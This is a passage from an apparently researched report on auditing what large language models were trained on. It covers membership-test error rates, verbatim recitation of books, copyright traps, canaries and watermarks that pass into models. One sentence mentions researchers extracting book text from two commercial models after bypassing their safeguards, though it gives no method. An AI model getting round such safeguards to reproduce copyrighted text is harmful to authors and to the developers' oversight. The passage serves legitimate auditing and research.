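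The experiments mainly used image models. The look-alikes were found in public datasets, produced by an image generator, or made by slightly altering images that the test had classified as non-members. The false positive rate on such images was up to several thousand times the rate on the whole dataset. Deliberately altered images are a harsh test, because nobody would come across them by accident. The images from public datasets are closer to what an honest auditor might accuse a company of using.

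Rezaei and Liu compare this with forensic science. When analysts estimate how likely a chance DNA match is, they consider the relevant population, because genetic variants differ in frequency between groups. By the same logic, the error rate for a disputed crime novel should be measured on crime novels that the developer did not train on. An error rate measured on general web pages could be far too low. The paper also cites a study of firearms examiners, whose false positive rate rose from 0.02 to 1.5 percent when the right gun was not always among the options.

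### Guarantees for a list of works

Liu and colleagues accept that an outsider can't calculate the error rate for one text in the sense that Zhang, Das and colleagues require. They instead try to limit the share of wrong accusations in a list. If a publisher names 50 books and 5 of them were not in the training data, this share, called the false identification proportion, is 10 percent. Their method aims to keep the average proportion, called the false identification rate, below a chosen limit.

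The auditor needs a calibration set of texts that the developer did not use, and calculates a p-value for each disputed text by comparing it with that set. The method then sorts the m disputed texts by p-value and compares the text at rank k with the limit

k · α / m

where α is the share of errors that the auditor is willing to accept. It finds the highest rank whose p-value is within its limit, and names that text and every text ranked above it. This is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, a standard way to handle many tests at once.

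Suppose there are ten disputed texts and α is 10 percent. The five lowest p-values are:

| Rank | p-value | Limit | Half the p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.004 | 0.01 | 0.002 |
| 2 | 0.012 | 0.02 | 0.006 |
| 3 | 0.025 | 0.03 | 0.0125 |
| 4 | 0.060 | 0.04 | 0.030 |
| 5 | 0.240 | 0.05 | 0.120 |

The standard procedure flags three texts. Liu and colleagues also estimate what share of the disputed texts the developer used, and multiply the p-values by the remaining share. If they estimate that the developer used half, they halve the p-values and flag a fourth text. They can make this adjustment because fewer unused texts mean fewer opportunities for a false accusation.

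The paper proves that the false identification rate is at most α in the limit as the number of disputed texts grows. In one experiment with WikiMIA and a Pythia model, with α set at 5 percent, the measured rate was 4.94 percent. But the proof assumes that the calibration texts come from the same distribution as the disputed texts, and the paper acknowledges that a large difference between the two distributions could invalidate the guarantee.

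In their experiments, Liu and colleagues met the condition that matters for false accusations by randomly dividing each collection in two, calibrating on the non-members from one half, and testing the texts in the other. In WikiMIA, both groups of non-members therefore described events from 2023 or later. In a real audit, the disputed texts would all be old, including those the developer had not used, while the calibration texts might all be new. An old, unused text could then get a low p-value just because older writing is easier for the model to predict. Liu and colleagues suggest calibrating on texts from after the cutoff or on private documents, but neither choice makes the distributions match.

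The lists are also short. On WikiMIA, with α at 10 percent, the method identified about 0.5 to 6 percent of the 460 members, or 2 to 27 texts, depending on the model and the membership score. Allowing 30 percent errors raised the best result to 53 percent. The members in this collection are older than the non-members, which probably made them easier to find.

The guarantees in *A Statistical Framework for Training Data Auditing of Large Language Models* (Niu, Ge and Huang, 2026) rest on exchangeability, which here means that swapping calibration texts with unused disputed texts would not change the probabilities of the scores. Niu, Ge and Huang prove that if the calibration texts don't match exactly, and the real probabilities differ from this ideal by at most δ for any event, each limit on the error rate rises by at most δ. A 5 percent limit becomes 7 percent if δ is 0.02.

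Because δ applies to all the scores together, differences too small to notice in one text can add up. Suppose a newspaper compares 1,000 old articles with 1,000 recent ones, and the developer trained on none of them. The loss has a standard deviation of 0.50 in both groups but is on average 0.02 lower for the old articles. The old articles would then have the lower average about 81 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if the groups were exchangeable. That makes δ at least 0.31 and raises the guaranteed limit from 5 percent to at least 36 percent. The actual error rate may be much lower, but the theorem no longer guarantees that.

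An outsider also can't measure δ, because that would require knowing which disputed texts the developer did not use. The method of Niu and colleagues also needs the model's probability for every token of a given text, as well as a small set of texts, some known to be in the training data and others known not to be. They suggest that the developer might help identify these texts, but a developer facing a lawsuit may refuse.

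The assumption is most credible when someone chose the calibration texts at random before the developer could collect anything. For example, someone writing an exam benchmark could write 2,000 questions, publish a random 1,000 and keep the rest private. If the developer used none of them, the test results for the two halves should differ only by chance, unless people discuss the published questions online. A developer that sets aside a random part of its data before training allows an even better comparison. Novelists and newspapers normally publish everything they consider good enough, so their unpublished work is not a random sample.

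### Weak evidence is still evidence

Zhang, Das and colleagues are writing about proof that should convince a judge, but they still consider membership tests useful for picking out promising candidates that a person will check by other means. Rezaei and Liu similarly think that such tests can guide an investigation but should not be the sole basis for a prosecution.

The strength of a positive result as evidence depends on how much more often the test flags works the developer used than works it did not. The word-by-word probability test has a reported average true positive rate of 42 percent and false positive rate of 5 percent on three commercial models. If a developer used 1,000 of 10,000 works, a test with these rates would correctly flag 420 of the 1,000 used works and wrongly flag 450 of the other 9,000. More than half of the accusations would be false, but a flagged work would still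 have a 48 percent chance of having been in the training data, up from 10 percent before the test.

That calculation assumes a false positive rate of 5 percent. The table shows the result for other rates, with the true positive rate still at 42 percent.

| Actual false positive rate | Works wrongly flagged | Share of flagged works that the developer used |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90 | 82% |
| 5% | 450 | 48% |
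| 20% | 1,800 | 19% |
| 42% | 3,780 | 10% |

In the last row, the test flags used and unused works equally often, so its result is no evidence of use. If the auditor can't rule out that case, a sceptical judge can reasonably give the result no weight. If the auditor has good reasons to think that the rate of wrong accusations is below 20 percent, the result makes it more likely that the work was used, although nobody can say exactly how much more likely.

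An auditor can look for such reasons without access to the training data. The auditor can run a blind classifier on the disputed and comparison texts. If it separates them easily, the comparison is unsuitable. If it fails to, that is only mildly reassuring, as the experiment with the blogger's posts showed. The auditor can also run the test on an older model that was finished before the work came out. If the test flags the work there too, something other than training on it must have caused the result.

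AI2's release could serve as the missing model in the study of OLMo 2, so the study shows how much having that model would improve the result. Even then, with a single threshold set for a false positive rate of 1 percent, the researchers' main score identified only 3.8 percent of the documents that the tested model had trained on once. At those rates, if half of the documents under test were in the training data, 79 percent of the accusations would be correct. That share would fall to 17 percent if 5 percent of the documents were in the training data, and to less than 1 percent if 0.2 percent were.

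For collections, the test had an 80 percent chance of detecting the use, at a significance level of 5 percent, when it was given 13 closely matched pairs of one used and one unused document. When the researchers replaced the exact comparison model with one that AI2 had trained on the same data in a different order, 14 pairs were enough. With the checkpoint that AI2 had saved before this stage of training, the test needed 87 pairs. These figures come from one small model and one stage of its training, and they assume that the auditor has matched unused documents.

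For a closed model, other evidence can make up for some of the uncertainty about the test. Suppose internal documents show that the developer trained on half of the 10,000 works but not which half. The same test would then correctly flag 2,100 works and wrongly flag 250, so 89 percent of its accusations would be right. If the false positive rate were really 20 percent, 68 percent of its accusations would still be right.

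## What does it prove when a model recites a work?

Zhang, Das and colleagues accept long word-for-word recitation as proof of training because a model is very unlikely to produce it by chance.

*Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual test, which prompts the model with the first 50 tokens of a passage and checks whether its output matches the next 50, about 38 words. Some versions also accept a continuation that differs by a few tokens.

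### How likely is a match by chance?

Zhang, Das and colleagues give a rough upper limit on how often such a test would wrongly accuse a developer:

false positive rate ≲ number of prompts tried / number of plausible continuations

The formula assumes that a model not trained on the passage is about equally likely to produce any plausible continuation. If there are a million plausible continuations, one prompt has a one in a million chance of producing the right one, and 100 prompts have at most a 100 in a million chance.

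Nobody can count the plausible continuations of a real sentence, but a low guess is good enough. Suppose that on average only two tokens would fit at each point in the text. The number of continuations then doubles with every token, and an auditor who tries 1,000 prompts gets these limits:

| Length of continuation | Plausible continuations | Limit on false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5 tokens | 32 | none (the formula gives more than 100%) |
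| 10 tokens | 1,024 | 98% |
| 20 tokens | about 1 million | 0.1% |
| 50 tokens | about 10¹⁵ | about one in a trillion |

A longer match isn't stronger evidence if the text is predictable. After "1 2 3 4", the only plausible continuation is "5 6 7 8" and so on, so the formula gives no useful limit even if the model goes on counting for 50 tokens. Zhang, Das and colleagues contrast this with the opening of a *New York Times* article about Russian bounties for killing coalition soldiers in Afghanistan. ChatGPT continued it with the article's actual words, although a journalist could have finished the sentence in many other ways.

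Most text lies somewhere between a list of numbers and a news report, and its plausible continuations are not equally likely. Suppose a model has never trained on a certain legal disclaimer but has trained on thousands like it, and gives each correct token a probability of 0.9. Its chance of producing 50 correct tokens in a row is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5 percent, so an auditor who makes 1,000 attempts will almost certainly see a match. If each correct token had a probability of 0.5, the chance of a match in a single attempt would be about one in 10¹⁵. Auditors should therefore choose passages with unusual wording over boilerplate.

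The prompt also must not contain the text that the model is supposed to recall. A chatbot told to repeat a sentence will usually do so. Cooper and colleagues tried this with 3,000 passages that a model had trained on and 3,000 that it had not, and the model repeated both kinds equally often.

One published method uses a computer search to find an artificial prompt that makes a model produce a chosen sentence, and counts the sentence as memorized if the prompt is shorter than the sentence. Cooper and colleagues used this method to get Llama 2 13B to produce the hockey player Wayne Gretzky's line "You miss 100% of the shots you don't take". They then got the same model to produce a remark that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made in 2026, long after the model was trained. A search that tries enough prompts can find one that works for almost any short sentence.

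### How often do false matches occur?

Cooper and colleagues measured the rate on OLMo 2 32B, whose training data is public. They took 5,000 passages from Wikipedia entries in the training data and 5,000 from entries dated after the data's cutoff. They gave the model 50 tokens of each passage and let it continue with the most probable token at every step.

On a test of only the next ten tokens, the model correctly completed 7.54 percent of the training passages and 1.84 percent of the later passages, about a quarter of the first rate. Someone who tested only the training passages would have counted all of the 7.54 percent as memorization. The true share of correct completions that didn't come from memorization may be slightly higher than a quarter, because the later passages mention newer events and could be harder to predict.

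When they checked 50 tokens, the rates were 0.74 percent and 0.04 percent. The second figure comes from a single passage, which the group found had been in the training data after all. This supports the common rule that a recitation should be at least 50 tokens long to count as evidence.

### Whole chapters from commercial models

Ahmed and colleagues tested four commercial models in August and September 2025 on 13 books, 11 of them still under copyright in the United States. They picked most of the books because an earlier study had found that Llama 3.1 70B had memorized them heavily, so the results don't represent books in general.

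The researchers gave each model the opening of a book, usually a sentence or two, and asked it to continue. If the reply roughly matched the book, they kept asking for more. The model received no other text from the book.

They scored the output by what they call near-verbatim recall. A program finds runs of words that occur in the same order in the book and the output. It joins runs separated by at most two words and discards any still shorter than 20 words. Then it joins the remaining runs separated by at most ten words and discards any still shorter than 100 words. Recall is the number of matching words left, divided by the number of words in the book.

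Suppose a model's attempt at a 1,000-word story contains, in order, 60 correct words, one wrong word, 50 correct words, eight wrong words and 30 correct words. Elsewhere it contains 80 correct words in a row. The program joins the first three runs and counts 60 + 50 + 30 = 140 words. It discards the run of 80, so the recall is 14 percent. The rule misses some real recitation to avoid counting coincidences.

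For *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, recall was 76.8 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 70.3 percent for Grok 3. Their longest near-verbatim passages were 9,070 and 6,337 words, and the requests cost $2.44 and $8.16, respectively. The other two models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1, recited text only after the group bypassed their safeguards.

Recall was 10 percent or less in most runs with the other books, but even a low percentage can be strong evidence. Grok 3's recall for *A Game of Thrones* was only 1.3 percent, which is still about 3,700 words in passages of at least 100 words each. GPT-4.1's recall for the same book was zero. It wrote scenes with the right characters and similar events, but in its own words, and it could have learned the plot from summaries.

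As a check, the group also tried a novel published on July 31, 2025, after the training cutoffs of all four models. None of the models got past the first step. One novel is a small control group, and the length of the passages is much stronger evidence for the Harry Potter result. The group mostly reported the best run for each book. That would be a serious flaw in a membership test, but it matters little here because even a million extra attempts would not make a chance match of several thousand words believable.

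These figures don't show how much of a book the models the companies have released since would recite. When Ahmed and colleagues checked again in December 2025, their procedure still worked on some of the systems.

Commercial models have also recited passages of more than 460 words from books after being fine-tuned only on other books (Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026, *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*). The paper's best-known figure, that the models reproduced up to 85 to 90 percent of a book, is much weaker evidence. Cooper (2026) critiqued it in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* after plaintiffs and prospective plaintiffs had asked about using the paper in lawsuits.

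Cooper accepts the long passages as genuine. But the percentage of a book counted as reproduced includes every run of five or more matching words, added up over 100 attempts at each excerpt. The prompts also contained plot summaries of the excerpts, so a model given a summary that mentions Frodo, Sam and a marsh may write "Frodo and Sam went down to the marsh" without having trained on the book. In 24 of the 243 combinations of book and model, the paper reported that the model had reproduced 20 to 51 percent of the book, even though no single answer contained a matching run of more than 20 words from the excerpt it was meant to reproduce.

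*Alignment Whack-a-Mole* checked for coincidences by comparing books with text that the models had generated for unrelated books, and found that 11.1 percent of a book matched on average. The prompts in that check summarized a different book, so it doesn't measure how much of a book's text its own summary revealed. Cooper would have repeated the whole procedure on books published after the models' training.

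The paper's breakdown shows that the problem varies greatly between books. In the tests on authors other than the one used for fine-tuning, 76.6 percent of the matching words were in runs of five to nine words, and only 5.6 percent were in runs of 50 or more. For Neil Gaiman's *Coraline*, however, GPT-4o produced runs of 50 or more words that together covered 68.9 percent of the book, which neither coincidence nor a plot summary plausibly explains.

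### Reciting text that the developer removed

The main objection to recitation as proof comes from Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*. Unlike an outside auditor, they could remove the text from the training data and train the model again.

In one experiment, researchers trained a model with 1.6 billion weights on 33.6 billion tokens of web text. They gave it the first 25 tokens of every training document, and it produced the next 25 exactly in 151,598 cases. They then deleted all exact copies of these 50-token sequences from the training data and trained a new model from scratch. The new model still completed about 40 percent of the deleted sequences.

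The researchers repeated the experiment with stricter deletion. In the strictest version, they deleted any 50-token stretch of training text that shared even five consecutive tokens with one of the sequences, and the retrained model completed only about 1 percent of the sequences.

Near-duplicates explain many of the cases in which a model could still complete a sequence after exact copies were deleted from the training data. If one website prints a famous quotation with a comma and another prints it without, deleting the first version leaves the second. Liu and colleagues searched the training data for a few randomly chosen sequences and found near-duplicates of every one. Shorter fragments of a sequence can also remain in other documents, and a model may learn to put them together.

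Most of the sequences that the model could still complete after the strictest deletion were predictable, such as counting in Roman numerals. GPT-2 XL, an older model trained on different data, could also complete many of them. The researchers found no case in which a model produced a complex passage that could not be explained by similar text or a simple pattern.

The 40 percent means that about two in five successful completions would have happened even without an exact copy in the training data. It is not the false positive rate for an ordinary passage, because the experiment included only sequences that the first model had already completed. The continuations were also only 25 tokens long, half the usual minimum, so they were more likely to be predictable text.

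Whether these completions are errors depends on what the auditor wants to prove. Cooper and colleagues count near-copies as members, and they object that Liu and colleagues treated such texts as non-members. Under the broader definition, most of the completions show that the model had trained on the words in some form. But if the auditor claims that the model trained on one particular copy, the accusation could still be false.

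In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) replicated the finding while training a model with 1.5 billion weights on 210 billion tokens. The model completed 74.4 percent of the sequences in the experiment, although it had never trained on an exact copy of them. The sequences were again specially chosen, so this figure doesn't mean that three quarters of all recitations are misleading.

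A developer could even produce the effect on purpose. Liu and colleagues took three texts that were too recent to have been in the models' training data, including part of a *New York Times* article, and produced up to 2,000 altered copies of each. They replaced random tokens in some copies and switched letters between upper and lower case in others. After fine-tuning on the altered copies, several models could complete the original text word for word or almost so. The developer of such a model could truthfully say that the original was not in the training data. But the developer would have needed the original to make the altered copies, so the recitation would correctly indicate that the developer had used it.

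### Which copy did the developer use?

A model that recites a paragraph from a novel may have learned it from the novel, a review, a collection of quotations or a fan site. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) describes this problem with Phi 4, a Microsoft model. Some of the book text that the researchers extracted was boilerplate, such as copyright notices and publishers' addresses. The quotations they extracted also appeared in many places online, so they concluded that Phi 4 might have learned them there.

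A book can also contain text older than the book. *Sunrise on the Reaping*, a 2025 Hunger Games novel, repeatedly quotes Edgar Allan Poe's poem "The Raven". Cooper and colleagues used the novel as an example of text that Llama 3.1 could not have been trained on, but they first had to remove the quotations. Otherwise, the model's memorization of Poe would have looked like memorization of a novel published after its training.

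The longer a recited passage is, the less likely it is that the model learned it from quotations. A review may quote a paragraph, but 9,070 nearly unbroken words of Harry Potter must come from something close to a full chapter or more. Ahmed and colleagues claim that a whole book was in the training data only for the four books that Claude 3.7 Sonnet recited almost completely. Otherwise, they claim only that the passages they extracted were in the data.

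Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues tried to find out where their models had learned the books. They searched two public collections of web text, with 3.7 trillion and 4.5 trillion tokens, for the 50 longest passages the models had recited from each book. About 90 percent of the passages longer than 150 words had no exact match in either collection. They found 80 of their 81 books in at least one of two pirated collections, Books3 and LibGen. They call this strong circumstantial evidence that some of the models were trained on complete pirated copies.

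The evidence that the model was trained on complete copies is stronger than the evidence that those copies were pirated. When the researchers ignored differences in punctuation and capital letters, only about 13 percent of the longest passages were missing from the web collections. Those collections don't include the whole web, so the missing passages may be elsewhere online.

That the books appear in pirated collections is weak evidence of which copies the developers used. If almost every well-known book is in such a collection, a developer that bought all its books would have trained on the same titles. This is realistic, since the paper itself mentions that Anthropic bought and scanned millions of printed books to train Claude. A model could recite a book identically whether it was trained on a scanned copy or a pirated file.

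An auditor can tell copies of a work apart only if they differ in a way that shows up in the model's output. The American and British editions of the first Harry Potter book differ in some of their wording, so a long recitation could show which edition the model had learned, but not whether the developer had bought it. A scanning error found in only one file would be better evidence, if the model reproduced the error and nobody had copied that file elsewhere.

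### Who benefits from the test

Recitation works best for authors whose books are famous. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* found a correlation of 0.70 between the number of ratings a book had on the website Goodreads and the share of the book that the models reproduced. That share includes the doubtful five-word matches, but the correlation fits the other evidence that widely copied texts leave stronger traces.

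A model's failure to recite a less famous work is almost no evidence that the work was missing from its training data. In the Wikipedia experiment, OLMo 2 failed on more than 99 percent of the 50-token continuations it was known to have trained on. Cooper and colleagues also tested *Killer Instinct*, a novel from the Books3 collection, which was in Llama 3.1's training data. They found effectively no evidence that the 70-billion-weight version had memorized it, so the novel's author could not have used recitation to show that Meta had trained on the book.

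A model can also memorize a passage without ever reciting it in practice. Cooper and colleagues examined this for *The Da Vinci Code*, using the probabilities Llama 3.1 70B gave to overlapping 50-token passages. Their baseline was the highest probability the model gave to any passage in a later book by the same author, excluding quotations from older texts. Passages covering 68.5 percent of *The Da Vinci Code* exceeded this baseline, which they take as evidence of memorization.

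Many of those probabilities were still tiny. If a model produces a passage with probability p on each attempt, the chance of seeing it at least once in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a model has probability p of reciting a passage on each attempt, an auditor needs about 3/p attempts for a 95 percent chance of extracting it. A probability of one in 10,000 requires about 30,000 attempts. A probability of 10⁻²¹ requires about 3 × 10²¹, which would take nearly seven times the age of the universe at a thousand attempts per second. Limiting the auditor to 100,000 attempts per passage reduces the share of *The Da Vinci Code* they could expect to extract word for word from 68.5 to 12.3 percent. To find the rest, the auditor needs the model's probability for each token of the book, which commercial interfaces do not provide.

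The settings of a commercial model and the filters around it can also prevent recitation. Ahmed and colleagues got very different amounts of Harry Potter from Gemini 2.5 Pro depending on how strongly they discouraged the model from repeating itself. Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues sometimes got an empty reply from the same model, with a notice that named the book and gave "recitation" as the reason.

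Such a notice is more informative than an ordinary refusal because it suggests that the model had begun to produce text from the book and that Google's filter had detected it. It also suggests that Google has a copy of the text for comparison. But Google could keep that copy only for the filter, so the notice doesn't show that the model was trained on it.

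## Can marks planted in advance give sound proof?

Mapmakers have drawn fake streets, and dictionary editors have made up names, to catch competitors who copied their work. *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models* (Meeus, Shilov and colleagues, 2024) proposes similar traps for AI developers. Anyone can see the fake street on a copied map, but a mark in training data leaves at most a faint trace in the model, and the work's owner has to find it.

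A canary is a random string that an owner places in published material to test a model for traces of it later. A newspaper could add a random nine-digit number to each article. In an example by Zhang, Das and colleagues, it hides a string in the web page's code, where a program copying the page would pick it up but readers would not see it. A hidden string avoids both problems with using unpublished drafts as comparisons, because the owner knows that every other string was equally likely to appear, and people do not quote or review a string they never see.

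### Why a random code makes retraining unnecessary

Suppose the newspaper publishes an article containing a code drawn at random from N candidates, and later ranks all N by a model's loss on each. If the draw did not affect the model, the published code has at most a k/N chance of being among the k candidates with the lowest loss. The same limit applies to any text chosen this way.

This follows because any finished model's losses put the candidates in a fixed order, and at most k of them can be among the k lowest. The newspaper had a 1/N chance of drawing each candidate, so its chance of drawing one of those k is at most k/N. This bound holds for every model the developer could have produced without the code, so it also holds on average over all of them.

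The auditor can therefore vary the code instead of retraining the model. The model may happen to assign a very high probability to 456-844-200, but this doesn't bias the test, because the newspaper was no more likely to draw that number than any other.

The auditor cannot test all one billion nine-digit numbers, but can compare the published code with a random sample of them. If the model's loss is lower on the published code than on every one of 999 sampled codes, the p-value is 1/1,000.

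Several codes can provide evidence together. Suppose 20 articles carry independent codes, each drawn from 1,000 candidates, and the newspaper decides in advance to count the codes that rank in the top 1 percent. If the developer used none of the articles, the expected count is 0.2. The chance of three or more is

1 − 0.99²⁰ − 20 · 0.01 · 0.99¹⁹ − 190 · 0.01² · 0.99¹⁸ ≈ 0.001

or about 0.1 percent. The newspaper has to choose the cutoff beforehand, because picking the most impressive one afterwards would make a false accusation more likely.

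A positive result still doesn't show which copy of the articles the developer used, because sites that repost them may keep the codes. The newspaper could partly settle this by putting different codes in the free and paywalled versions.

### How often does a mark have to appear?

The k/N limit protects the developer from false accusations, but it does not help the owner if the model retains nothing of the code. Meeus and colleagues measured retention by inserting traps into public-domain books, a different one in each. Most traps were random text generated by a language model. The group's partners then trained CroissantLLM, a model with 1.3 billion weights, on 3 trillion tokens that included these books.

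For comparison, the group generated more traps in the same way but left them out of the training data. Chance alone determined which set a trap fell into, so differences in date or style cannot explain the results. The table gives the AUCs for a score equal to the model's loss on a trap divided by a reference model's loss on the same trap.

| Length of trap | Inserted once | 10 times | 100 times | 1,000 times |
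|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 tokens | 0.490 | 0.515 | 0.524 | 0.557 |
| 50 tokens | 0.510 | 0.506 | 0.521 | 0.627 |
| 100 tokens | 0.550 | 0.552 | 0.639 | 0.748 |

The best result, an AUC of 0.748, required 100,000 tokens of trap text in a single book, slightly more than the average length of the books. The model also trained on each book twice. That much trap text would be impractical in a printed novel, but an online publisher could spread it over many pages and hide it from readers. Meeus and colleagues confirmed that a web crawler collected a trap from an invisible part of a page. They also found that less predictable traps were easier to detect. For the longest and most repeated traps, the AUC rose from about 0.65 with predictable text to about 0.8 with unpredictable text.

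Results for a much larger model are more encouraging. In *Proving membership in LLM pretraining data via data watermarks*, Wei, Wang and Jia (2024) studied BLOOM, a model with 176 billion weights and mostly public training data. Nobody had planted canaries in that data, so they used hashes, which are random-looking strings of letters and digits that a program computes from files. Many hashes appear in posts on the question-and-answer network Stack Exchange. The researchers compared the model's loss on each hash with its loss on random strings of the same length.

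Hashes that occurred more than about 90 times in the training data were reliably detectable at a false positive rate below 5 percent. One 128-character hash occurred only 12 times, yet the model's loss on it was ten standard deviations below the average for random strings. Two other hashes occurred often but gave weak results, because most of their occurrences were in a single document. Repeating a mark across many documents therefore seems to work better than repeating it within one.

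The gap between 90 and 1,000 repetitions probably has much to do with how much text each model trained on for its size. BLOOM trained on about two tokens per weight and CroissantLLM on about 2,300. In smaller experiments, Wei, Wang and Jia found that marks became weaker when they added training data and stronger when they enlarged the model. If a developer trains on far more text per weight than BLOOM's did, an owner could need many more than 90 copies. *Hubble* (2025) planted passages in the training data of a model with 8 billion weights and 500 billion training tokens, and also found that detection improved with the number of copies.

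These results suggest that 20 codes appearing once each would usually go undetected. The newspaper would do better to put the same long code on a few hundred articles. In the experiments by Wei, Wang and Jia, marking more than about 200 documents brought little further improvement, but a longer string still helped because the average loss varies less from one long random string to another. A single code can give a very low p-value because the auditor can compare it with as many generated alternatives as needed.

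### Invented facts

To rank codes by their loss, an auditor needs log-probabilities for text the auditor chooses, and commercial interfaces mostly don't provide them. With text-only access, the auditor can check whether the model writes out the code. If a model does not depend on which code was drawn and writes 1,000 different nine-digit numbers, the chance that one of them is the published code is at most one in a million. But this check can miss a code that training made only slightly more likely, because the model may never write it out.

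In *Robust Data Watermarking in Language Models by Injecting Fictitious Knowledge* (2025), Cui, Wei and colleagues instead plant passages about something that does not exist, with made-up attributes. These passages read like ordinary text, so a filter that removes strange strings is less likely to catch them. An auditor can then ask the model about the invented thing. Models memorized the passages better when they were longer, more numerous and more varied in the attributes they described.

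The k/N argument would apply here too if the owner drew the attributes at random. Suppose a newspaper invents a village and picks its founder's name from 1,000 equally likely names. A model that never trained on the invention, or on anything derived from it, has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of naming the founder on its first attempt. However, the newspaper would misinform any readers who believed the invention, and if they repeated it, the model could learn the name from someone else's website.

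### Watermarks that pass into a model

A text watermark spreads its signal over all the words. In one common scheme, the program that generates the text combines a secret key with the preceding tokens to choose which part of the vocabulary is "green" for the next position, then makes green tokens more likely. If a quarter of the vocabulary is green at each position, about 25 percent of the tokens in ordinary text are green. Watermarked text contains a higher share, which only someone with the key can measure.

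Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) found in *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* that a model trained on watermarked text becomes slightly more likely to produce the watermark's green tokens. They had one Llama model generate 100,000 watermarked pairs of instructions and answers, and fine-tuned an older Llama model on mixtures of watermarked and ordinary pairs. They then prompted the fine-tuned model with instructions and counted the green tokens in its answers.

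The preference is far too weak to detect in a single answer, so the group scored 600,000 tokens. By chance, about 150,000 of these would be green, with a standard deviation of about 335. If 25.3 percent were green, the count would be 151,800, more than five standard deviations above the number expected by chance. A count at least that high would occur by chance in about one in 25 million tests.

With text-only access, the test gave p-values below 10⁻¹⁰ even when only 1 percent of the fine-tuning data was watermarked, if the auditor had a record of the watermarked texts. Without that record, the test needed about 10 percent of the data to be watermarked to give a p-value below 10⁻⁵.

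The count also has to leave out repetitions and anything the model could have copied from the prompt. The prompts were watermarked, so a model that repeated their phrases also repeated their green tokens. Before the group excluded such tokens, the average p-value for models that had never trained on watermarked text was below 10⁻³⁰. Afterwards it was 0.42, close to the 0.5 expected by chance. *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?* (2025) also warns about copying from the context.

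AI companies can watermark their chatbots' output, so the same test can show that one developer trained a model on another's output, though not that it meant to. Sander and colleagues point out that people paid to write training data have used ChatGPT to do the work, and a developer could unknowingly buy watermarked text from them.

Later training weakens the trace. When the group fine-tuned a model a second time on text written by people, the average p-value rose from 10⁻¹⁵ to 10⁻⁸. This test used the model's own predictions, not just its answers. *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models* (2023) found that models trained to produce watermarked text lost this ability after fine-tuning on ordinary text. A test that adds up very weak signals from many tokens may still find a trace when the watermark is too faint to detect in normal use.

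### Marking a dataset by rewriting it

A dataset written by people has no such watermark, but its owner can have a language model rewrite it with one. *Leave No Trace* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for this called TRACE, which uses Google's SynthID-Text watermark. The owner publishes only the rewritten version. To test a model, the owner asks it questions from the dataset and scores the answers with the watermark's secret key.

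TRACE scores only the tokens where another language model is most uncertain about the next token. When one word is almost inevitable, the watermark could hardly have changed the choice, so scoring it would mostly add noise. In the main experiments, TRACE scored 40,000 of 100,000 generated tokens.

The researchers fine-tuned three models with 3 to 7 billion weights on each of four datasets. The p-values ranged from 0.05 to 2 × 10⁻¹⁷², and most were extremely small. For one model trained on a dataset of instructions, the p-value was 2.2 × 10⁻⁹⁴, and it was still 2.6 × 10⁻³⁶ after further training on 2.94 million unmarked examples.

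The check for false positives suggests that TRACE's formula may misjudge how much the score varies by chance. For the same 12 combinations of model and dataset without watermarked training, no p-value was below 0.10, but six were 0.98 or higher. In a well-calibrated test, p-values for unused data are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so if the 12 tests were independent, six values that high would occur less than once in a million times. If the formula does misjudge this variation, a different key could produce a false alarm. The very small p-values are still good evidence of a trace, but a judge should not take 10⁻¹⁷² literally as the chance of an error.

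*Dataset Watermarking with Provable Black-Box Detection* (Huang, Chaudhuri and Wang, 2026) avoids this problem by relying on the random draw, as a canary does. The owner secretly draws 250 pairs of common words at random and has a language model edit the dataset so that the two words of a pair appear in the same example more often. The auditor later sends the suspect model the request "Please generate a QA question" 20,000 times and checks which pairs appear together unusually often in the answers.

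Suppose there are 10,000 possible pairs, of which 400 appear together unusually often. If the model never trained on the dataset, about 10 of the 250 secret pairs should be among those 400, give or take 3. Finding 25 would be strong evidence of training. The limit on false positives holds for any model because, as in the proof for canaries, the model's answers stay fixed and only the random draw of secret pairs varies. The limit also requires that the request contain no information about the secret pairs. Huang and colleagues tried 1,000 random keys on each of two unmarked models, and the false positive rate generally stayed at or below the chosen level.

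They fine-tuned four open models, the largest with 9 billion weights, on 1,000 questions from each of three benchmarks. At a significance level of 5 percent, their test detected the training in 58 of 60 runs, compared with 36 for TRACE. When they mixed the marked questions with research abstracts so that the questions made up about 3.3 percent of the training tokens, the median p-value was still below 0.05 for all four models. At 0.7 percent, it was below 0.05 for only the two largest.

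These text-only results all come from fine-tuning, usually with several passes over the data. Huang and colleagues leave to future work tests on a model's main training run, where the trace would probably be much weaker.

Rewriting can also change material in ways its owner doesn't want. The edits by Huang and colleagues preserved the correct answer for 96 percent of questions from the MMLU exam collection, according to a language model acting as judge. The makers of a benchmark would want to check the other 4 percent. A novelist would probably not let software change her sentences at all.

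### When the order is already random

A benchmark may contain a usable mark even if nobody planted one. If its makers shuffled the questions before publication, the published order was drawn at random from all possible orders. Even ten questions can be arranged in 3,628,800 ways. A model that never trained on the file should assign the published order a higher probability than other orders only by chance.

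*Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren, Meister and colleagues, 2023) turned this into a test. The simple version takes the log-probability of the whole file in its published order and ranks it among those of shuffled versions, just as an auditor ranks a canary among other codes. Reaching a very low p-value this way would require an impractical amount of computation, because it needs so many shuffled versions. A second version therefore splits the file into 50 blocks and compares the log-probability of each block in its published order with the average for about 50 shuffled orders. It then uses a t-test to check whether the published orders are more probable overall.

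Researchers trained a model with 1.4 billion weights on Wikipedia text and ten shuffled benchmarks. The test detected all seven benchmarks that appeared at least ten times in the training data, with p-values below one in ten billion, but missed all three that appeared once, with p-values between 0.16 and 0.48. In a further experiment, about four copies were enough for detection.

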